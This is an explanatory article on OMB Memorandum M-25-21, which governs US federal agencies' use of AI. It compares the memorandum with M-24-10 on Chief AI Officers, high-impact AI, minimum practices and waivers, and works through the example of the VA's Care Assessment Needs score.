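# OMB Memorandum M-25-21: the 2025 rules for how US federal agencies use AI

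## The law and the earlier memorandum, 2020 to early 2025

Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on April 3, 2025. The memorandum told federal agencies how to adopt artificial intelligence and how to govern and control their use of it. It replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, and continued to carry out a duty that Congress gave OMB in 2020. ML Strategies (2025), a government relations firm, described M-25-21 and its companion on procurement, M-25-22, as the new administration's first binding AI policies.

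### How an OMB memorandum binds agencies

OMB is the White House office that carries out the president's policies for the internal running of the government. It has a budget arm, a management arm and an arm that reviews legislation, according to Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law review article on M-24-10 and its replacement. The management arm regularly issues memoranda on how agencies buy and use technology. Friedler and Selbst call the two AI memoranda "intermediate instruments". A president states principles in an executive order, agencies make thousands of particular decisions, and OMB has to write something in between: specific enough that it can check compliance, general enough to fit both a detector of invasive bullfrogs and a model of suicide risk among veterans. (Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House,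 so the article is partly an insider's account.)

Agencies must follow these memoranda, but the public gets no rights from them. Vought wrote in a footnote that M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and M-24-10 had the same words. A person who loses a benefit because an agency relied on an untested model therefore cannot sue on the basis of the memorandum alone, and would need other law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process or the Administrative Procedure Act. *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*, a legal note on Mondaq, points out that M-25-21 legally binds only agencies, though contractors may be affected by what agencies do under it.

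That leaves enforcement mostly to OMB. In 2023 some commenters on the draft M-24-10 asked OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined in its published reply, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It wrote that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit in advance to penalties that no statute or executive order specified.

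### What Congress required

The *AI in Government Act of 2020* became law on December 27, 2020 as part of a large year-end spending act. Section 104 is the part that matters here. Within 270 days, the OMB director had to issue a memorandum to the head of every agency, in coordination with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and after consulting the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Congress listed four things that the memorandum must do:

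1. inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage it;
2. recommend ways to clear obstacles to AI use without giving up civil rights and liberties or the country's economic and national security;
3. set out good practice for finding, assessing and reducing discriminatory impact, bias and unintended consequences, including policies to identify the data behind the algorithms;
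4. provide a template for the plans that agencies must write in response.

Within 180 days of the memorandum or any update to it, each agency head must send OMB a plan for complying with it and post the plan on the agency's website. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to may instead post a written determination saying so.

Congress also ordered OMB to publish a draft of the memorandum for public comment within 180 days of enactment, "to help ensure public trust" in the government's applications of AI. OMB had to update the memorandum within two years of issuing it, and then every two years for ten years. The Act also created an AI Center of Excellence for a five-year term, which ended in December 2025, but it set no expiry date for section 104.

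Under this timetable, the draft was due in late June 2021 and the final memorandum in late September 2021. OMB published the draft on November 1, 2023, and the final memorandum on March 28, 2024, about two and a half years late.

In the meantime, two other instruments provided partial guidance. The first was Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), which President Trump issued in December 2020, a few weeks before the Act. The order, published in the Federal Register, set out principles for AI use outside national security and defense, and Trump assigned OMB to govern them through common policy guidance. It also started the AI use case inventory, the list that each agency keeps of its uses of AI. According to *Administration Releases New Executive Order Directing Federal Agencies on Artificial Intelligence*, by the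 law firm Wiley, a council of agency chief information officers had 60 days to settle the format for listing non-classified, non-sensitive uses, and the agencies' own deadline was counted from that step.

The second law was the Advancing American AI Act of December 23, 2022, which Congress passed when OMB had still not issued its memorandum. Both this Act and the 2020 Act appear in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Responsibility of Director*. Congress told OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing the overdue guidance, along with the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the views of civil rights experts, academics and industry. The Act made the inventory a statutory requirement for five years, covering current and planned uses, and required a public version. It exempted the Department of Defense from the inventory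 and the intelligence agencies from the whole Act. It also told OMB to develop a way to make AI contracts follow the guidance, and to review that method at least every two years.

Both Acts use a definition of "agency" that includes independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Orders 13960 and 14110 left out. Both OMB memoranda therefore cover those regulators.

### How OMB came to write M-24-10

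President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. As Friedler and Selbst recount, Biden ordered OMB to develop minimum risk management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. They trace the content of these practices to about a decade of work on algorithmic harm by advocates, academics and industry. That work informed the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper from the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and through it M-24-10.

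OMB's draft came out two days after the order. OMB took comments from November 2 to December 5, 2023 and received 208 written submissions. It took some of the advice. After complaints that agency officials would have too much freedom to waive the safeguards, it required them to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of it. It added a section on sharing the government's custom-built AI code. It also changed the lists of uses it presumed to be consequential and moved them to an appendix, where it could revise them more easily.

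Some commenters proposed tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act, and others proposed an exhaustive list of covered uses. OMB rejected both because, it said, risk depends heavily on context and nobody could list every relevant use across agencies' many missions. Several commenters also feared that agencies would use the exemption for national security systems to keep immigration or law enforcement tools outside the rules. OMB kept the exemption, mainly because Biden's order required it.

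The final text, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), carries the name of Shalanda Young, then OMB director, and has three main parts.

Under the governance part, every agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to promote and oversee its use of AI. The CFO Act agencies, roughly two dozen large agencies required by statute to have a Chief Financial Officer, also had to set up an AI governance board. Each agency had to publish a compliance plan within 180 days and inventory its AI uses at least once a year. From 2024, the inventories had to identify the consequential uses and describe how the agency managed their risks. The Department of Defense did not have to list its uses individually, but it had to release aggregate figures.

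The innovation section required CFO Act agencies to publish an AI strategy within a year and encouraged all agencies to remove obstacles in data, computing and hiring.

The part on risk created two categories. *Safety-impacting AI* covered significant effects on such things as human life, the environment and critical infrastructure. *Rights-impacting AI* covered effects on civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity and access to services. The test for both was whether the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action. Agencies had to put minimum practices in place for these uses by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI. Intelligence agencies did not have to follow this part.

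The order to stop is the strongest provision in the memorandum, and one commenter doubted that OMB had the power to issue it. OMB cited three sources of authority: section 104 of the 2020 Act; a clause of the 2022 Act that lets the director address any other relevant concern "to ensure appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data"; and its older power to set binding policy on agencies' information technology. The first two look weaker than the third. Section 104 uses the verbs inform, recommend, identify and provide, none of which plainly amounts to a power to forbid. The clause in the 2022 Act is in a subsection that is mostly about contracts and expires on December 23, 2027, and it can be read as covering data rather than AI systems as such. The general power over information technology has none of these problems and is probably the main source of OMB's authority for the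 order.

### January 2025: one order revoked, another replaced the policy

President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, 50 days after the comply-or-stop deadline. That day he signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked a long list of Biden orders, including Executive Order 14110. He also told the directors of two White House policy councils to review what the government had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

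On January 23, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance" and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its procurement companion, M-24-18, as necessary to fit that policy. Biden's order had been revoked three days earlier, and the new order refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110". People sometimes credit 14179 with that revocation, and its opening section could suggest this by declaring that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", but no operative clause revokes 14110.

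M-24-10 stayed in place after both orders until Vought rescinded it on April 3, ten days after the 60-day deadline. Agencies had reason to treat it as provisional, because Trump had told them to grant all available exemptions from measures they had identified for suspension or repeal but could not yet change.

OMB still had to have a memorandum on agency AI use after January 20, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order but cannot repeal a statute. The statute required much less than M-24-10 contained.

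| Element of M-24-10 | Legal basis left after January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|
| A government-wide memorandum on agency AI use | Section 104 of the AI in Government Act |
| Public compliance plans | The same section |
| Yearly AI use case inventories | Executive Order 13960 and the Advancing American AI Act |
| A Chief AI Officer in every agency | No express requirement; section 104 calls only for OMB to identify officials' responsibilities |
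| Minimum practices, with an order to stop non-compliant uses | No express requirement; OMB relied on the general authority described above |

The text of the two Acts therefore did not require OMB to keep the CAIOs or the order to stop, but it kept both. Friedler and Selbst find this continuity the most striking feature of the replacement, given the politics around it, and argue that the government needs documents of this kind to function. The inventories, which have a separate legal basis, have also continued. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists the 2022 Act, Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21 as the sources of the reporting duty.

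### Public comment and the next update

OMB appears to have issued M-25-21 without a public draft. Vought's memorandum has no note like the one on the first page of M-24-10, where Young recorded the 2023 consultation. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that OMB revised the memoranda in coordination with the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The law required OMB to publish a draft of M-25-21 for comment only if the memorandum was a new original, not an update. Congress attached the comment requirement to "the memorandum required under subsection (a)", meaning the original one, and did not mention comment on later updates. Vought wrote that the 2020 Act "required the issuance of this memorandum", which sounds more like a new original. Reading M-25-21 as an update still seems better, because Vought told agencies to keep filing compliance plans every two years until 2036. That end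 date fits a schedule that began with M-24-10 in March 2024, with a first update due by 2026 and ten more years after that.

The same uncertainty affects the next deadline. OMB issued M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, almost a year before the first update was due on March 28, 2026. If the two-year intervals run from that due date regardless of when OMB acts, the next update is due by March 28, 2028. If they run from the latest memorandum, or if M-25-21 counts as a new original, the next update is due by April 3, 2027.

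## April 2025: Chief AI Officers and the push for faster adoption

OMB sent M-25-21 to agencies on April 3, 2025, and released it to the public four days later, according to *White House releases guidance for AI acquisition and use in government* (2025), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper. Much of the memorandum covers who is in charge of AI inside an agency and how the agency should adopt more of it.

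### Whom and what the memorandum covers

The memorandum applies to cabinet departments, the military departments, government corporations, the Executive Office of the President and the independent regulators. The statutory definition of "agency" excludes a few bodies, including the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, and government-owned laboratories run by contractors. Some duties apply only to the CFO Act agencies.

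An agency must apply the memorandum to AI that it develops, uses or acquires, and to AI that others handle on its behalf. A very small model counts as AI. Software that only follows rules people wrote for it does not. Vought kept five exclusions that were already in M-24-10:

- AI that works as a component of a national security system, which other policies govern;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for agency use;
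- regulation of AI outside the government;
- assessments of an AI product because its provider is a target of an enforcement or national security action;
- metrics and standards for general use.

The enforcement exclusion applies only when an agency examines a tool to find out whether the tool itself breaks the law. The memorandum still covers an agency that uses the same tool to investigate someone else.

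The memorandum excludes national security systems, whichever agency owns them, so the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must still follow much of it for their other systems, with partial exemptions. As under M-24-10, neither has to inventory its individual uses of AI or describe its most important uses in a public strategy, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. M-25-21 drops the earlier requirement to report yearly totals for uses that are not individually inventoried.

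### The Chief AI Officer in the two texts

Vought gave agency heads 60 days to "retain or designate" a CAIO. Many only had to retain one, because at least 57 agencies had a CAIO by July 2024, according to *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary by the Washington think tank Brookings.

| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may serve | An existing official, such as the chief information officer, with significant AI expertise | Same |
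| Share of the job | At CFO Act agencies, AI specifically must be a primary role | No such rule |
| Rank at CFO Act agencies | Senior Executive Service or equivalent | Same |
| Minimum grade elsewhere | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Access | High enough to deal regularly with agency leaders, including the deputy secretary | Same |
| Notice to OMB of a change or vacancy | Within 30 days | Same |
| Responsibility for the memorandum | "Primary responsibility" on behalf of the agency head | No such statement |
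| Listed duties | 21: ten on coordination, four on innovation, seven on risk | Ten, one of which has five parts on high-impact AI |

Two of these changes make the post easier to fill. A chief information officer at a large department can now take the title without committing to spend a set share of the job on AI. At smaller agencies, the minimum level for the post fell by one grade on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, whose top grade is GS-15.

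The list of duties is shorter partly because M-25-21 states many of the old ones in fewer words. The CAIO still advises the agency head, maintains the inventory, oversees compliance with the rules on AI risk, and is the only official who can waive a safeguard. Vought added a duty to help track AI spending. He removed Young's requirements that CAIOs promote equity and inclusion in AI governance, carry out risk assessments where necessary, and set up controls to keep the agency from using non-compliant AI.

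Vought also narrowed the CAIOs' monitoring duty, a less visible change that may matter more than the others. Young had told CAIOs to help set up processes for monitoring the performance of their agency's AI applications in general, but Vought limited this to high-impact applications. A CAIO may still monitor an ordinary chatbot or document-sorting tool, but the memorandum no longer lists that as part of the job.

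The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the new CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". This overstates how much their promotional role changed, because Young had already told CAIOs to remove barriers to responsible AI use and to advocate for AI's benefits within the agency and to the public. The balance did move toward adoption, but mostly because Vought cut back CAIOs' supervision of lower-risk uses.

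### Boards, the council and the level at which officials accept risk

Each CFO Act agency must have an AI governance board, which can be an existing body. As under Young's 2024 memo, M-24-10, someone at the level of deputy secretary chairs the board and the CAIO is vice-chair. M-24-10 also said that these roles should not go to other officials and that the full board, including the deputy secretary, must meet at least twice a year. M-25-21 has neither rule, so a board could seldom meet and still comply.

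The required membership is also narrower. Offices for IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, and civil rights and liberties must still be represented. Procurement, human resources, program evaluation and the program offices that run the AI now have to be included only "when relevant". M-25-21 drops the requirement to represent equity, along with Young's suggestion that agencies consider including their inspector general.

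Vought made the Chief AI Officer Council the main body for coordination across agencies. M-24-10 had relied on a council described in Executive Order 14110, which had been revoked, so the council needed a new basis. The OMB director or a senior OMB official chairs it. Its members are the CAIOs of the CFO Act agencies and representatives of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and any other agencies the chair chooses. They coordinate AI use outside national security systems and share templates, technical resources and examples. The council expires on April 3, 2030, five years after the memorandum, unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

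The CAIO Council's *Leadership & Members* web page lists Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer (CIO), as the council's head. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* that he was due to leave the CIO post at the end of August 2026.

The most significant change in governance is probably that agencies must now enable trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess, reduce and accept the risks of AI uses. Accepting risk here means approving a use of AI while knowing what could still go wrong. In a footnote, Vought encouraged agencies to choose officials who answer for the program's results.

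There is a good case for letting managers decide, because the manager of a benefits program knows the work better than a committee at headquarters does and can act faster. The White House also argued that accountability for AI would now follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. But a manager whose success depends on a program's output has a reason to accept risks that fall on other people. For high-impact AI, Vought required that a reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system comment first. For other uses, the protection depends on how each agency interprets "appropriate", which the memorandum does not define.

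### What agencies must do to adopt more AI, and what they should do

**AI strategies.** Each CFO Act agency must publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI use. Young had also required a strategy and gave agencies a year to publish it. That deadline passed on March 28, 2025, six days before Vought replaced the memorandum. Vought gave agencies 180 days to produce strategies under the new terms, using an OMB template. Each strategy must list the agency's most important current and planned uses of AI and assess the agency's "AI maturity", meaning its capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, manage the risks and comply with the law. It must also include a plan for improving that maturity, covering infrastructure, data, research tools, risk management, staff and future investment. Agencies no longer have to explain how they will encourage diverse perspectives or check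 AI against equity goals.

**Internal barriers.** Young had recommended that agencies change their practices on computing infrastructure, data and cybersecurity. Vought's M-25-21 requires every agency to review its internal policies on those subjects and on privacy within 270 days, and to update them where necessary. These policies determine, for example, whether a developer may use open-source libraries, or how long a new system waits for a security authorization. Agencies should also aim, where possible, to use models that need less data and computing power and are easier to explain.

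Agencies must share custom-developed AI code with other agencies if the application is in active use. This includes model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. The requirement does not apply if the law restricts sharing, if a contract prevents it, if it would endanger national security, privacy or the public's rights or safety, or if it would put the agency's own operations at risk. These exceptions are unchanged. The duty to publish the code as open source is weaker than before because it now applies only "where practicable". Vought also left out Young's advice to share the rest of a project when part of it has to stay closed.

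**American AI.** M-25-21 declares it US policy to buy American and to maximize the use of AI products and services "developed and produced in the United States", consistent with applicable law. M-24-10 had no such preference. The overview of M-25-21 states only that agencies "should" follow this policy, and the memorandum does not define when a product counts as American. This makes it hard to classify a product that combines, for example, a US company's software with an open model from abroad. M-25-22, the companion memorandum on procurement, takes the preference further.

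**Workforce.** Nearly all of M-25-21's workforce provisions are encouragement rather than requirements. Agencies should use existing training, including the yearly courses from OMB and the General Services Administration, and recruit people who have built and deployed AI systems. The memo leaves out Young's earlier recommendations for a designated "AI Talent Lead" in each agency, consultation with unions on training, and help for employees whose work AI affects.

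The memorandum is unclear about whether agencies must write a policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. It says that agencies "should" develop one, but the item is in a list that begins "Agency heads must", and the table of required actions at the end of the memorandum gives it a deadline of 270 days. The law firm Wiley counted the policy among the requirements in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025). The list and the deadline make that the safer reading for an agency.

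The dates below count from April 3, 2025.

| Deadline | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 (60 days) | Every agency | Retain or designate a CAIO |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | CFO Act agencies | Convene an AI governance board |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | OMB | Convene the CAIO Council |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | CFO Act agencies | Publish an AI strategy |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Every agency | Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that it does not use and does not expect to use covered AI |
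| December 29, 2025 (270 days) | Every agency | Update internal policies; develop a generative AI policy ("should") |
| April 3, 2026 (365 days) | Every agency except intelligence agencies | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI; publish summaries of determinations and waivers |

Brookings gives the last deadline as April 15, 2026, because it misdates the memorandum to April 15, 2025.

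### Reactions to the new emphasis

The administration argued that process had held agencies back. In the White House announcement, Barbaccia said agencies had fallen further behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Lynne Parker of the Office of Science and Technology Policy said the new memoranda would remove unnecessary restrictions and save money. The accompanying fact sheet contrasted a "forward-leaning" approach with the "risk-averse" one of the Biden years.

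Neither document gives figures for the delay, and the available numbers do not obviously support the claim. Agencies reported more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories, over twice the 2023 total, according to MeriTalk. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and agencies may still have been slow compared with private companies. The fact sheet's examples of successful AI, such as detecting lung nodules at the Department of Veterans Affairs and navigating a Mars rover, were already in use when the new policy came out. M-24-10 had been in force for only a year, so it could explain at most a small part of any long-running gap. Older procurement and security rules are a more plausible cause.

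In a commentary of May 8, 2025, Brookings saw mostly continuity. It pointed to the CAIOs, the council, the governance boards and the inventories, and concluded that OMB had reinforced the Biden-era structure when it could have dismantled it. Agencies could therefore still use the experts they had hired and the oversight processes they had built. The comparison above supports Brookings on the structure, but less on the duties of the bodies and officials within it, since the boards have no minimum number of meetings and the CAIOs have fewer duties toward ordinary AI. Brookings's claim that the memorandum "cements" the CAIO position seems too strong, because no statute expressly requires the post.

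The memo was close to what industry groups had requested. In comments on the administration's planned AI action plan, the Alliance for Digital Innovation urged the government to focus on AI with significant legal or safety effects and to spare low-risk office uses, as reported in MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*. The alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) both wanted faster procurement. After the memo's release, Gordon Bitko of ITI encouraged officials to keep drawing on industry's expertise, according to Washington Technology's *Industry awaits how OMB AI guidance on paper will be implemented* (2025). Manoj Saxena of the Responsible AI Institute, an advocacy organization, welcomed the decision to keep the chief AI officers and their council.

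Civil liberties groups were more guarded, mainly about enforcement. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in a statement reported by Washington Technology that the core requirements survived "on paper". For Anex-Ries, the real test was whether OMB would apply them to every agency, including the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. Press reports had suggested that DOGE was using AI in ways that could compromise sensitive data. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said the group would press for stronger guardrails where OMB had scaled back protections.

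*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, argued that M-25-21 leaves more to each agency's discretion, and that agencies differ greatly in their capacity to use that discretion well. Some chief AI officers are career officials with their own technical staff. Others are acting officials or also hold an unrelated job, and have little support. Langevin also objected to the lack of uniform qualification requirements and minimum resources for the post. Vought required "significant expertise in AI" but set no test for it.

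GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, a roster last updated on October 19, 2026, lists the chief information officer as CAIO at Commerce and Labor, and the chief data officer as CAIO at Agriculture. It lists acting CAIOs at State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use for AI.) M-24-10 already allowed an official to hold two posts, but it required AI to be a primary part of the CAIO's job at the large agencies. M-25-21 removed that requirement, the only rule that limited the practice there.

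## April 2025: one category of high-impact AI and its safeguards

M-25-21 keeps M-24-10's central rule that an agency relying on AI for consequential decisions must take certain precautions or stop using it. But Vought merged the two categories of consequential AI into one, cut the list of precautions from fifteen to seven, and changed the ways an agency can avoid them.

### What makes a use high-impact

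AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests:

1. a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
3. their access to essential government services or resources;
4. people's health and safety;
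5. public safety or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

Friedler and Selbst find that the high-impact category covers largely the same systems as the old rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories. The new definition leaves out effects on the climate and the environment, which Young's had covered. But it drops the old rights-impacting category's limit to decisions about a specific person or organization, so a model that decides which neighborhoods get more inspections could now qualify more easily.

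Neither memorandum defines "principal basis", so agencies have to decide for themselves when an AI output is one. The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can rest on other evidence as well. In a footnote, Vought accepts that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, because the decision does not mainly rest on its output. But a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, as *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* (Frazier, 2025) also notes. An agency therefore cannot take a use out of the category just by having an employee sign off. If that employee approves nearly every fraud flag without opening the file, the flag is still a principal basis for the decision. It is less clearly one when an investigator treats it as one lead among a dozen and builds the case from bank records.

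### The presumed list and what triggers it

M-25-21 also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list is not exhaustive. It includes:

- traffic control and the safety-critical functions of infrastructure;
- patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the allocation of care in public insurance;
- law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime and matching faces;
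- risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry to the United States;
- decisions on federal benefits and the detection of benefit fraud;
- hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal in federal jobs;
- translation, when the response is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision.

Langevin worries about a planned Medicare test of AI in prior authorization, the step in which an insurer approves a treatment before paying for it. That use would fall under the health care entry if the AI's output were a principal basis for delaying or refusing treatment.

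M-25-21 narrows the wording that triggers the presumption. Young's presumption applied when an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, while Vought's applies when AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action in a listed category. Under the old wording, if a model significantly influenced parole decisions, an agency had to presume it was rights-impacting until the CAIO found otherwise in writing, even if the model was not a principal basis for those decisions.

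The new wording repeats half of the definition, the requirement that the output be a principal basis for a decision. On a literal reading, if an agency decides internally that the output is not a principal basis, the presumption never applies and the agency has nothing to document. But the section on determinations requires written documentation when an official finds that a use "in these categories" does not meet the definition, which suggests that the agency must document that decision too. The second reading seems better because the list would otherwise have little effect, though the text is ambiguous.

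### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, the agency must do the following.

1. Test the AI before deployment, prepare a plan for reducing its risks, and identify the expected benefits. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data must test in another way, for example by querying the service and studying the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It must cover the AI's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The agency's independent reviewer must comment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign.
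3. Monitor the AI in use, through testing and periodic human review "where feasible". Monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data or its setting. The agency must respond with "appropriate" mitigations.
4. Train and assess the people who operate the AI, so that they can interpret its output and act on it. The agency decides how often.
5. Provide human oversight "suitable" for the use. The AI must also have a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable" and consistent with the agency's existing practices.
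6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects, "when appropriate". The agency may use an appeals process it already has.
7. Give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and use it in decisions about the AI.

M-25-21 uses phrases like "where practicable" to qualify the duties on appeals and feedback, which most directly serve affected people, but not the duties to test, write an impact assessment and train operators. M-24-10 also used such phrases, so some of the softening comes from the earlier memo.

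A bigger difference is that Young's memo, M-24-10, set a standard for the results. Agencies were not supposed to use an AI if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks, or if tests did not show that it would deliver those benefits. M-24-10 therefore already required agencies to weigh benefits against risks, though Langevin describes the new assessment as a move toward doing so. M-25-21 adds a cost analysis and a named official's signature, and it removes the instruction not to use an AI that fails the comparison. An agency must still stop using an AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risks.

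### Four ways to avoid the practices

| Way out | Who decides | Ground | Report to OMB | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determination | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO in writing | The use is on the presumed list but does not meet the definition | On request | Required |
| Waiver of one or more practices | The CAIO, who cannot delegate the decision | Following the practice would raise overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Within 30 days | Required |
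| Pilot | The CAIO, who certifies it | The program is limited in scale and duration | No separate report | Not required |
| Outside the definition | The agency, through its own review process | The use is not on the list and does not meet the definition | No separate report | Not required |

Determinations became easier to make. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could make one, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, the manager who wants to use the AI could make the determination, although the CAIO can overrule it at any time. M-25-21 is inconsistent on reporting, since its main text has CAIOs provide determinations when OMB asks, while its table of required actions calls for yearly reports.

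The rules for waivers hardly changed. The two memoranda give the same grounds in the same words, although Langevin considers the new standard more permissive. Young had already required public disclosure of waivers, which Brookings describes as new. A CAIO must base each waiver on a written assessment of the particular system and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. Frazier expects the value of the safeguards to depend on how often agencies get waivers. That seems only partly right, because determinations and pilots require less paperwork and could matter as much.

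The pilot exemption is new. Young had exempted only evaluating products before purchase and testing in controlled conditions, and had encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing. Under M-25-21, a pilot can involve real members of the public, who must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable". The memorandum does not define "limited", so a CAIO could certify a pilot with thousands of participants.

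### A worked example: the Care Assessment Needs score

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to find patients at high risk of hospitalization or death. Friedler and Selbst quote VA's own description of it as "a set of risk-stratifying logistic regression models". A logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a probability:

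p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Each x is a fact from the patient's record, such as the number of recent hospital stays. Each b is a weight estimated from data on earlier patients. CAN scores run from 0 to 99, and a higher score means greater risk.

The memorandum covers even very small models, so an equation this short can count as AI even if it looks more like ordinary statistics. Patient risk assessment is also on the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

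It is harder to say whether the score is a principal basis for a decision. ExecutiveGov quotes Stephen Fihn, who led the score's development, describing how a member of the care team would use it. She works down a list of the highest-risk patients, notices a man who has been in the hospital twice in a month without getting extra services, and talks with his primary care provider about a referral. The score looks like a principal basis for deciding whom to contact, because it determines which patients are considered first, and those far down the list may never be considered. This is an interpretation of the memorandum, not VA's stated position. VA could argue that the score only prompts a discussion and that clinicians decide on the referral.

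VA has said that every high-impact system needs an impact assessment and a risk mitigation plan before use, according to Air Force Times. The steps below are hypothetical.

To test CAN, VA could run it on old records not used to train it and compare the predicted risks with what happened to those patients. In the impact assessment, VA would compare the ranked list with doctors' referrals made without it. VA would also have to consider whether hospitalization is a good measure of need, since a sick veteran who lives far from a hospital may rarely be admitted. A VA statistician from another office could review the assessment, and the head of the primary care program could sign to accept the risk.

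VA would monitor whether the predictions get worse as patients and treatments change. If it began using the score to triage patients with a new infection, the change of purpose would count as a significant modification and require a reassessment. Staff would learn in training that a score of 95 is a ranking, not a 95 percent chance of death. For oversight, clinicians would make the referrals and could refer a patient with a low score, and a fail-safe would return them to ordinary referrals if the scores stopped updating. Staff and veterans could send feedback through existing surveys. Appeals are the weakest step. VA could extend its process for disputes about care, but a veteran whom nobody called has little reason to know there is anything to appeal.

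Each way out would also work differently for CAN:

- An official could write a determination that staff always read the full record and that the score is therefore not a principal basis. VA would have to publish a summary of the reasoning.
- The CAIO could waive a testing requirement if switching the score off in the meantime would put more patients at risk.
- A score in routine national use would not qualify as a pilot, but a new version on trial at two clinics might.
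- The same score could fall outside the definition if VA used it only to forecast total demand for nurses.

### What the new memorandum dropped

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI contributed to a decision against someone | Required for rights-impacting AI, with contact details and any right to appeal | No requirement |
| Choice of a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, "when possible" |
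| Discrimination | Test for significant disparities between demographic groups; reduce those that cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity | Describe data on protected classes; plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor for violations of civil rights law |
| Human review of AI in use | At least yearly, with new tests | Periodic, "where feasible" |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, "where appropriate" |
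| Appeals | Rights-impacting AI | All high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |

The loss of notice also weakens the appeals that remain. The Brookings commentary *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of someone who loses a government service because an AI flagged fraud. Other laws often require the agency to tell that person about the loss, but if they don't know that an AI was involved, they may argue about the wrong thing.

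The rules on discrimination also now depend more on what the law already forbids. Friedler and Selbst point out that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the text. They connect this with Trump's Executive Order 14281, which came later in April 2025 and rejects disparate impact as a theory of discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a practice with neutral rules produces worse results for a protected group. Algorithmic discrimination usually takes this form, since a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

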